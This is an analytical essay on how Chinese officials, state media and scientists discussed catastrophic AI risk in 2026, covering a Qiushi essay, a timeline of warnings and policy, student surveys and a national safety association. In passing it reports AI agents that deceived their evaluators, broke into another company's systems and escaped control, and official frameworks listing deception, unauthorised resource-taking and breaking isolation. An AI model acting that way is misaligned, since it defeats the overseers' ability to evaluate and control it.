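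A *Global Times* editorial dismissed the essay the next day and called the proposal a Cold War tactic. When a reporter asked about it at the foreign ministry's regular briefing on 14 September, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

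Guo's words were not clearly China's reply to the week's predictions of doom, though much of the foreign press took them that way. He was answering a question about an essay that described China itself as a grave danger, and he did not say that AI was safe or that the researchers at Anthropic were wrong. "Confrontation" and "vicious competition" fit the essay's passages on China and chips much better than a worry about rogue machines, while "fearmongering" could refer to either.

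Xinhua's English report *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented Guo's remark as a response to chief executives who wanted to slow AI down, and it did not mention chips. Foreign readers would therefore not have noticed the ambiguity, and the report made Beijing sound more firmly opposed to a slowdown than Guo's own words did. If Xinhua's editors had wanted to persuade foreigners that China was open to restraint, they would have done better to explain that Guo was answering a man who wanted to keep chips from China.

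On Godwin and Miller's scale, a remark at a routine briefing is the lowest kind of official protest, and the *Global Times* editorial is not on the scale. If China's leaders had wanted to rule out a slowdown for good, they could have chosen a foreign ministry statement or a *People's Daily* editorial. They had a reason to keep the reply low-level, because Xi and Trump were due to meet on 24 September with AI on the agenda.

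Chinese readers could learn that AI might kill them, and Chinese reporters covered the American calls to slow down as news, but no official outlet in this episode recommended a slowdown. The episode does not show whether Beijing objects to any slowdown or only to one that comes with export controls, because Amodei had put the two in one essay. Asking the ministry about Pachocki's proposal would have been a clearer test, but no reporter seems to have done so.

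The September coverage suggests that Chinese readers did not get a milder message than foreigners. The warnings of extinction appeared in Chinese, and the dismissive response was also published in English. This counts against the theory that official outlets discuss catastrophe mainly to impress foreigners. The coverage was more comforting to Chinese readers in another respect, because the laboratories that had lost control were always American, so a reader could believe all of it and still feel that China was safer. The Straits Times imagines that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI simply by shutting it down, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible.

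### Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi*

Two months later the danger came up in *Qiushi*, a far more authoritative publication. Its issue dated 16 November 2026 included an essay on global AI governance signed Qing Yuan (青原). The essay became famous among foreign specialists for one sentence, in which Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, that AI might develop unexpected goals during an "intelligence explosion", and that this might even threaten human survival.

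Qing Yuan states the first part of the sentence as fact and the rest as a possibility. The translation is also in some doubt. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers understand the original phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence. Qing Yuan may therefore not have meant specifically an AI that improves itself faster and faster. The threat to human survival is the same in either translation.

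The sentence appears near the middle of the first of the essay's three parts, where Qing Yuan lists risks that cross borders. The list starts with faked recordings of politicians, followed by automated attacks on water and electricity systems, and then autonomous weapons that could turn a mistake into a war. It ends with AI escaping human control, which Qing Yuan introduces as more alarming than the others. Qing Yuan uses the list to support a political conclusion, that no country can manage these risks alone, and then turns to the gap between rich and poor countries.

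In the second part, Qing Yuan says international cooperation is failing because negotiations are slow, there are too many forums, and countries do not enforce what they agree. Qing Yuan is harshest about "certain countries" that have imposed round after round of export controls, split the AI industry's supply chains and formed exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan argues that this has destroyed trust and made it harder to cooperate on military AI or assess risks jointly. The reader is meant to connect the two parts and conclude that America's chip restrictions endanger everyone, because AI could threaten human survival and only cooperation can prevent that.

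That argument is useful to Beijing, but it could have been made without the sentence about survival. Faked recordings and attacks on power stations also cross borders, so they would have supported the same complaint about export controls. Somebody chose to include the more frightening claim, or at least not to cut it, in a journal whose editors check wording closely.

The remedies in the third part are much milder. Qing Yuan recommends better tools for detecting risks, rules that leave each country free to choose its own system, room for industry to experiment, red lines, and computing power for developing countries. Qing Yuan also says that AI must always remain under human control, but does not call for slowing down. Since the great powers distrust each other, Qing Yuan suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That is sensible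 diplomacy, but it means the most serious danger in the essay would be among the last that governments discuss.

The sentences in this part on keeping AI under human control, and on opposing countries that stretch the idea of national security, also appear almost word for word in Zhong Yan's July article and echo Xi's speech that month. The warning about human survival has no close match in Zhong Yan's article or in the passages of Xi's speech that Qing Yuan quotes. The warning is more interesting because the author was not just copying an approved phrase, but it is also less official for the same reason. By Godwin and Miller's rule, Xi's milder sentence about human control still outranks it.

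Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk that an outlet this authoritative had used. The idea itself had appeared before. A commentary on the internet regulator's website had mentioned threats to human survival, and Zeng had been using the word "extinction" for years. In November, the Central Committee's own journal then printed the idea without attributing it to a foreigner or a professor.

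jacquesthibs raises the possibility that the essay expresses only the journal's own view. On that reading, it contains no new policy, and Sheehan's remark about its language does not contradict this. An official can fear that AI will threaten human survival and also believe that China should build it first. Showing a change of policy would take stronger evidence than an essay, such as a speech in which Xi repeated the warning in his own name.

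*Qiushi* comes out on the 1st and 16th of every month, so the essay's date doesn't show that it was timed for Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen three days later, on 19 November. An essay about shared dangers and harmful export controls would have suited that meeting well, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" for AI. The editors may have chosen the subject with the summit in mind, though Xi's speech in July and the summer's accidents were reasons enough to publish it.

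### Who Qing Yuan is

The essay gives no post or institution for its author, which is one reason to suspect a pen name. Party publications have long published articles by writing groups, which write on behalf of a leader or an institution and sign with an invented name. The name is often a pun. During the Cultural Revolution, a group from Peking and Tsinghua universities signed its articles Liang Xiao, which sounds like "two schools" in Chinese.

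*Qiushi* has a house pen name of this kind, Qiu Shi (秋石, "autumn stone"). The translator of a 2014 essay published under that name, *We Must Grasp Ideological Work with a Firm Hand*, explains that it sounds exactly like the journal's name and takes it as an obvious sign that the essay gave the editorial board's opinion. The AI essay did not use the pen name, though the board could have used it if it had wanted readers to recognise the warning as its own.

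The name Qing Yuan more closely resembles Zheng Qingyuan (郑青原), the byline on a series of political articles in *People's Daily* in 2010, which ends with the same two characters. Chinese readers speculated about who Zheng was. According to an editor's note translated by China Media Project (2010), the name belonged to a writing group, not a person. The "Qingyuan" in both names also sounds like 清源, "to clean up the source", a common phrase for correcting mistaken ideas.

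So Qing Yuan is probably a pen name and could well be a collective one, but the similarity does not prove either. Writers for a newspaper and a journal could choose the same pun sixteen years apart, and a single scholar can use a pen name. Whether a group or one person wrote the essay affects how much weight to give its sentence about human survival. If a group wrote it on instructions, several officials probably approved that sentence, but if one specialist wrote it, the editors may only have allowed it.

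On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished the first part of the essay as a separate article, under the name of one of its columns and with a link to the original. The reprint included the warning about survival but not the criticism of export controls, which is in the second part. This was mild promotion of the essay, and it weakens the suspicion that the warning was included only to support a complaint about chips. However, editors who reprint the opening of a long article may simply want people to click on the rest. The two people credited with planning the reprint, Sheng Wei and Zhou Luming, had also edited Zhong Yan's article about loss of control in July, so they may account for much of the website's attention to the subject.

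## Whether the scientists lead the Party's position or follow it

Qing Yuan wrote in *Qiushi* in November 2026 that AI might threaten human survival, but Zeng Yi had been saying so for more than three years. This order of events is evidence against the simplest version of state signalling, in which officials think of a message and professors then deliver it. It is much weaker evidence that Zeng and his colleagues persuaded the Party.

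### The timeline

Most of the early dates below come from Sheehan and from Singer and colleagues.

| Date | Scientists | Party and state |
|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | Yao starts to mention AI safety in talks | Leaders already want AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" |
| 2021 | Gao, Huang and colleagues call runaway self-improvement catastrophic by default | September: the science ministry's ethical norms, drafted by Xue's committee, require constant human control |
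| March to July 2023 | Zeng signs the pause letter; Zeng and Zhang Ya-Qin sign the extinction statement | The Politburo backs AGI while noting its risks; an ambassador asks for a "stop button" |
| October 2023 | Yao and Xue co-write an article that mentions extinction; the International Dialogues begin | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative calls for human control of AI |
| March 2024 | Yao and others propose red lines on self-copying, power-seeking and deception | |
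| July 2024 | Yao says people could be "eliminated" | The Third Plenum calls for a system to supervise AI *anquan* |
| September 2024 | | The first AI safety governance framework covers self-copying and power-seeking |
| February to April 2025 | The AI safety association opens in Paris | The Politburo holds its second study session on AI |
| Later in 2025 | Yao, Zhang and Zeng sign the superintelligence statement | The second framework adds "preventing loss of control" |
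| July 2026 | Zeng says the risk of extinction "has always existed" | Xi calls for timely measures against loss of control |
| September 2026 | Zeng discusses escaped AI agents on state television | The third framework covers AI that deceives its evaluators; the foreign ministry dismisses "fearmongering" |

Scientists described most of the dangers before official documents did. Sheehan places the paper by Gao and Huang before the norms of September 2021, and he calls those norms the first hint that worries about frontier AI had reached policymakers. The scientists' red lines came six months before the first framework's passage on AI that copies itself and seeks power. Deception took longer to reach an official framework. The third framework's identifiable risks include deceiving evaluators, taking resources without permission and breaking out of isolation, according to Zheng Youde's commentary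 for the business news outlet Yicai on 20 September 2026. The scientists had drawn a red line against deception two and a half years earlier.

Chinese officials adopted or proposed some safeguards before the scientists called for similar ones. When the scientists who met near Oxford in October 2023 proposed registering powerful models, Chinese regulators had been making companies register recommendation algorithms since 2022. The scientists also wanted a way to shut down dangerous systems, and China's ambassador had asked for a "stop button" at the United Nations three months earlier.

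In two cases the dates are too close to tell who influenced whom. Xi's initiative and the article by Yao and Xue both appeared in October 2023. Yao gave his speech about elimination a few weeks before the Party released the decision of the Third Plenum, a Central Committee meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years. Officials spend months drafting such a document, so the speech can hardly have prompted the clause on AI.

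Shared wording is better evidence of influence than dates. In 2021 Xue's committee issued norms to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and two years later Xi's initiative used almost the same phrase. Sheehan thinks the initiative echoed the norms and turned one ministry's principle into one that the top leadership endorsed. Xue may have helped to write a sentence that Xi adopted. But Xue's committee belonged to the ministry, so the norms were already an official text as well as a scholar's recommendation, and it makes little sense to ask whether the scientist or the state came first. The phrase is also ordinary enough that two groups could have written it independently.

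### Why coming first proves little

If scientists warn about AI risk often enough, some of their warnings will precede official documents by chance. Suppose the well-known Chinese scientists gave six public warnings a year, at random times. The chance that at least one fell in the three months before any given official document would be 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78 per cent, even if the warnings had no influence on officials. Outsiders looking for a precursor to a document can also pick the closest match from several years of speeches.

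Scientists and officials were also reacting to the same events. Sheehan finds that technical and political discussion of AI safety in China sped up together after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The two groups also read, or read about, the same foreign thinkers. Sheehan points out that researchers around the world had long debated the arguments in Gao's 2021 paper. In July 2026, Zhong Yan used an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to explain the Hugging Face break-in on *Qiushi*'s website. In the example, an imaginary AI is told to make as many paper clips as possible and ends up covering the planet in them. An official who had never heard of Gao's paper could have learned the same argument from Bostrom.

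The passage on deception in the third framework is weak evidence of influence for a similar reason. It came two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems and deceived the people evaluating them, so the drafters didn't need a 2024 statement to get the idea. The first framework is stronger evidence. In September 2024 there had been no famous accident in which an AI copied itself or sought power, so the drafters must have got those dangers from somebody's argument. Chinese scientists had made that argument in Beijing in March and presented it to senior officials the next day, though the drafters could also have found it in foreign papers.

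If the scientists were leading the Party, officials should also have adopted some of their more demanding proposals. But officials have not agreed to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety, submit to international audits or prohibit superintelligence. Sheehan told Thompson in September 2026 that advocates of AI safety had long been drawn to their conclusion, whereas "China's political leadership has not". He thinks Chinese leaders judge each new piece of evidence without that conclusion in mind.

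The scientists' influence on companies looks weaker still. The 2024 red lines ruled out AI that improves itself without human approval, and Zhipu's chief executive signed them. By November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". This would not necessarily break the red line, since the company's engineers would presumably approve the training, but it brings Zhipu closer to doing so.

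### How the safety association came about

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the clearest case of scientists and policy advisers getting something they wanted from the state. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents. The idea came from Britain and the United States, which announced the first government institutes for AI safety at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. China attended the summit, and several well-connected Chinese experts wanted China to have an institute too, partly so that they could take part in the discussions these institutes were about to hold.

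Their wish became public in June 2024 at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, when Max Tegmark raised the subject on a panel and several Chinese participants responded enthusiastically. Some people took the Third Plenum's clause on AI in July as encouragement. Groups then began to compete for the role of national institute. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent the national one. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide that named a national research network. Months passed without an official announcement.

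The association finally opened in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit that Xue's institute helped to host. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, said the association had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government supported it, but they thought the state planning commission was one possibility.

Its founders avoided several things that might have caused trouble at home:

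- They linked existing universities, laboratories and ministry research centres and did not create a new agency, so the government did not have to pick a winner among the rivals.
- They gave it no power to test Chinese models, although some of its members test models themselves. The British institute had an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 staff, while the Chinese association had no visible staff or budget of its own.
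- They put safety before development in the English name and development before safety in the Chinese one, which follows the order of the Party's formula.
- They included a research centre under the industry ministry that had done little work on AI risk. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been there to speak for development, or simply to handle administration.

At the launch, the association circulated a document in English and Chinese. Both versions mention AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". In the English version, the association asks scientists and governments to set early warning *thresholds* for such systems. In the Chinese version, it asks only for early warnings (预警), which does not commit anyone to a number that a Chinese model might one day exceed.

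Singer and colleagues call the association a significant victory for people who had long warned about catastrophe. But the experts seem to have provided only the idea and the contacts, while the state decided when the association would open and gave it no authority over companies. The association's website was only in English, which supports the view that the government mainly wanted a place in international talks. An organisation meant to change how Chinese laboratories behave would presumably publish in Chinese.

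Two months after the launch, a readout of the Politburo's study session on AI referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues suggest that the association's leaders may have influenced this. The readout does resemble the Paris document, but the Third Plenum's decision had already called for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" in a passage on biological dangers. The Politburo's staff may simply have applied the usual language of Chinese disaster planning to AI.

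### What people say without their names attached

Professors give speeches under their own names, and their employers are publicly known. Anonymous surveys are less exposed to political pressure, but there are few of them and they mostly cover students.

The largest survey, published by the Jamestown Foundation, ran in April 2024 on online forums open only to current students of Peking University and Tsinghua. It received 1,028 valid responses, split almost equally between the two universities. Only 17 per cent agreed that AI might threaten the existence of the human race, while 64 per cent disagreed. Thirty-five per cent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems, and 43 per cent opposed it. American polls on similar questions had found between 51 and 61 per cent in favour. Eighty per cent of the students thought that AI would do more good than harm,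 but 85 per cent wanted the Chinese government to regulate it.

Yao, Xue and Zhang teach at one of these universities and Huang and Gao at the other, so the professors are more alarmed than the students around them and were not just repeating the common view on campus. The students had not picked up the idea of AI extinction from official sources either, as they might have if the state had been promoting it heavily at home.

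The survey also bears on the seven scientists' silence about surveillance. When asked which risk concerned them most, 27 per cent of the students chose surveillance, more than chose any other risk. If it worries so many students at the country's best universities, it has very likely occurred to their teachers. But the question did not specify who was doing the watching, so some students may have had companies in mind. The students also could not be certain of their anonymity, because the researchers paid them between 3 and 20 yuan each through their WeChat accounts. That could have made some of them more wary of choosing surveillance, in which case the true figure would be higher.

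In 2023, Zeng's research centre polled 566 people about the pause letter, which he had signed. Only 27 per cent supported pausing the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6 per cent wanted to pause research on all large models. About 91 per cent supported compulsory rules on ethics and safety for large models used in public services. Zeng published these figures, though someone trying to manufacture support for a pause would have had good reason to withhold them.

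Researchers are harder to survey than students. The Center for Long-Term AI, a group connected with Zeng, asked Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields whether "strong AI", roughly AI at or above human level, was possible. About 76 per cent thought it was, but most did not expect it before 2050. The survey predates the advances of 2026, and the same people might now be much more confident that strong AI is possible or expect it much sooner.

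Technical papers offer a different kind of evidence, because few officials will read a benchmark and diplomats have little use for one. According to Singer and colleagues, Chinese laboratories were publishing noticeably more work on AI safety by 2023, including long surveys of alignment methods. One group built SALAD-Bench, which tests whether a language model will help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or psychological manipulation. China News Service reported in July 2026 that Zeng's team had listed 176 harmful patterns of human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in current models, which Zeng took to mean that most of the danger had not yet appeared. A recent DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder describes the behaviour of AI agents as "untrustworthy", according to Thorbecke.

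Researchers who only wanted to please foreign visitors would not usually spend a year building a benchmark. But safety papers bring their authors citations and promotions just as other papers do, and much of this work extends research from Western universities. The papers are good evidence that these researchers take the technical problem seriously, but it is hard to tell from them how likely the researchers think extinction is. Sheehan noted in 2024 that most of the work came from universities and that leading Chinese companies had published relatively little.

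### Disagreement in public

At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Gao called AGI a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen argued that research should urgently shift towards safety.

Gao may not have changed his mind since 2021. He could believe that a self-improving AGI would be catastrophic and also that nobody will build one for a long time. But the timing fits poorly with the signalling theory. Gao helped write the starkest early warning when officials rarely discussed the subject, and he sounded calm in the same month that the Party put AI *anquan* into a major decision. If the scientists had been following instructions, he should have become more alarmed as official interest grew, or at least sounded as alarmed as his colleagues at an event that the authorities wanted foreigners to see.

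Scientists also disagree about how to respond to the risk. According to Guancha, Zeng argued at the World Peace Forum in July 2026 that people should never let an AI make decisions for them, because no AI could ever be completely safe. Gong Ke, an engineer and former university president, started from nearly the same premise in an interview with the magazine *Caixin* that October, but thought it wrong to demand absolute safety and stop moving forward. Gong wanted flexible regulation, with ethical rules built into the engineering. The interview's headline quoted the Party's phrase that not developing is the greatest insecurity.

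The roboticist Chen Xiaoping raised different concerns at a Beijing forum in July 2026, where Zeng also spoke. Chen named accidents in production, failures of intelligent infrastructure, growing social division and the public's poor understanding of AI, and wanted better data, compliance with each industry's rules and human checks where necessary. Zeng talked about the values that models learn from the internet, and wanted to give them something like empathy and moral judgement.

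Officials would be comfortable with Gong's and Chen's positions and with Mei Hong's scepticism, so these disagreements are only modest evidence that scientists can speak freely.

### After Beijing rejected a slowdown

On 14 September 2026, the foreign ministry dismissed Dario Amodei's appeal. This made it riskier for scientists to call for a slowdown, but not to warn about loss of control. The same day, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published the third AI safety framework. According to Thorbecke, the framework refers to a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance over whether this could exceed human control. A scientist who warned about runaway AI the next day would therefore have been repeating an official concern.

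Zeng had taken the strongest position, telling an audience in Washington in April that "we should stop superintelligence". On 27 September CCTV News, part of the state broadcaster, quoted him at length in a report on OpenAI's escaped agents. Zeng said that the agents had not meant to hurt anyone but had used unacceptable methods, and that this was the real risk of AI. He thought that whether people lost control still depended on how well they guarded against risks that had not yet appeared. He called existing regulation inadequate and said that companies could not be left to police themselves, so he wanted neutral bodies to monitor them. He also wanted a broader channel between China and the United States than their trade talks. He did not mention extinction or ask for a slowdown in these answers.

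This looks like a retreat from what Zeng said in April, but his earlier record makes that less certain. In spring 2023, he defended the pause letter in *Wenhui Bao* and said AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change (沈, 2023). Weeks later he assured readers of the Chinese-language *Global Times* that neither of the foreign statements he had signed was meant to hinder AI's development. His section of the article appeared under a heading that described near-term risks as more urgent than distant ones. His tone had therefore varied between Chinese outlets long before September 2026. CCTV's producers also chose the subject and the quotations, so they could have cut a call for a halt if he made one.

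Parts of the interview were mildly bold. Zeng supported independent evaluators for AI companies on state television, two weeks after the ministry had attacked Amodei's essay, which also proposed them. But he did not mention Amodei, and plenty of people in China want independent testing. The governments he criticised were those of the countries where the incidents had happened, which in practice meant the United States. He was following an official text when he explained the new framework to viewers. He said, for instance, that each AI agent should have its own identity so that investigators could trace what it had done.

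In the same report, Xue's deputy, Xiao Qian, recalled Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub that grows up, and said people were now discovering it was less adorable than they had thought. She argued that if every country believed it had to win the AI race, safety might receive less than a tenth of total investment and fall steadily further behind. Her criticism of the race itself goes further than asking for better safeguards, though Chinese officials also object to the idea of a race.

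Xue's own statements are harder to compare. On 19 August, before the rejection, Yicai reported a television discussion in which he said that self-improving AI might cross a critical line and become uncontrollable. He proposed technical red lines like the safety rules against nuclear proliferation. On 8 October a Shandong broadcaster's news service published an article in which he began by claiming that global AI governance had moved in 2026 from forming a consensus to building institutions. He has worked on institutions for years, so writing about them doesn't suggest that he had abandoned his August warning. It also doesn't show what he thinks of a slowdown.

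Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist who is now a partner at a Chinese venture capital firm, came closest to asking for one, though he was not among the seven. In late September he said that people should immediately put more effort into testing models "rather than expanding the boundaries of model capabilities", according to Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says*. Following his advice would presumably slow the growth of capabilities, but he could give it without using the word the ministry had just rejected. He also works in business, where companies have disagreed about slowing down. Eric Xu of Huawei, for example, suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could even "feel the risks".

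Chinese newspapers could still discuss a slowdown after the ministry's remarks. On 1 October *Science and Technology Daily*, a state newspaper, ran a long article with a headline about whether AI development needed to slow down. Its reporter, Hu Dingkun, cited Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of leading laboratories in favour of slowing, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the computer scientist Andrew Ng against it. He concluded that neglecting safety and worrying about it too much both seemed undesirable. He quoted no Chinese scientist on either side, even though three of the country's best known had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence a year earlier. He may only have been covering an American argument, but this was also the one question on which quoting Yao or Zeng could have put a Chinese scientist in open disagreement with the foreign ministry.

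There is too little evidence from these weeks to tell whether Yao, Gao, Huang, Zhou and Zhang Ya-Qin repeated their earlier positions or backed away from them, and the lack of evidence should not be taken to mean they were silent. Yao's position would be the most informative because he signed the prohibition, has more standing in China than any other computer scientist, and has less need than a younger colleague to worry about his next appointment. If he repeated the call to stop superintelligence after September 2026, in Chinese and to a Chinese audience, it would be very hard to explain as something the state had asked him to say.
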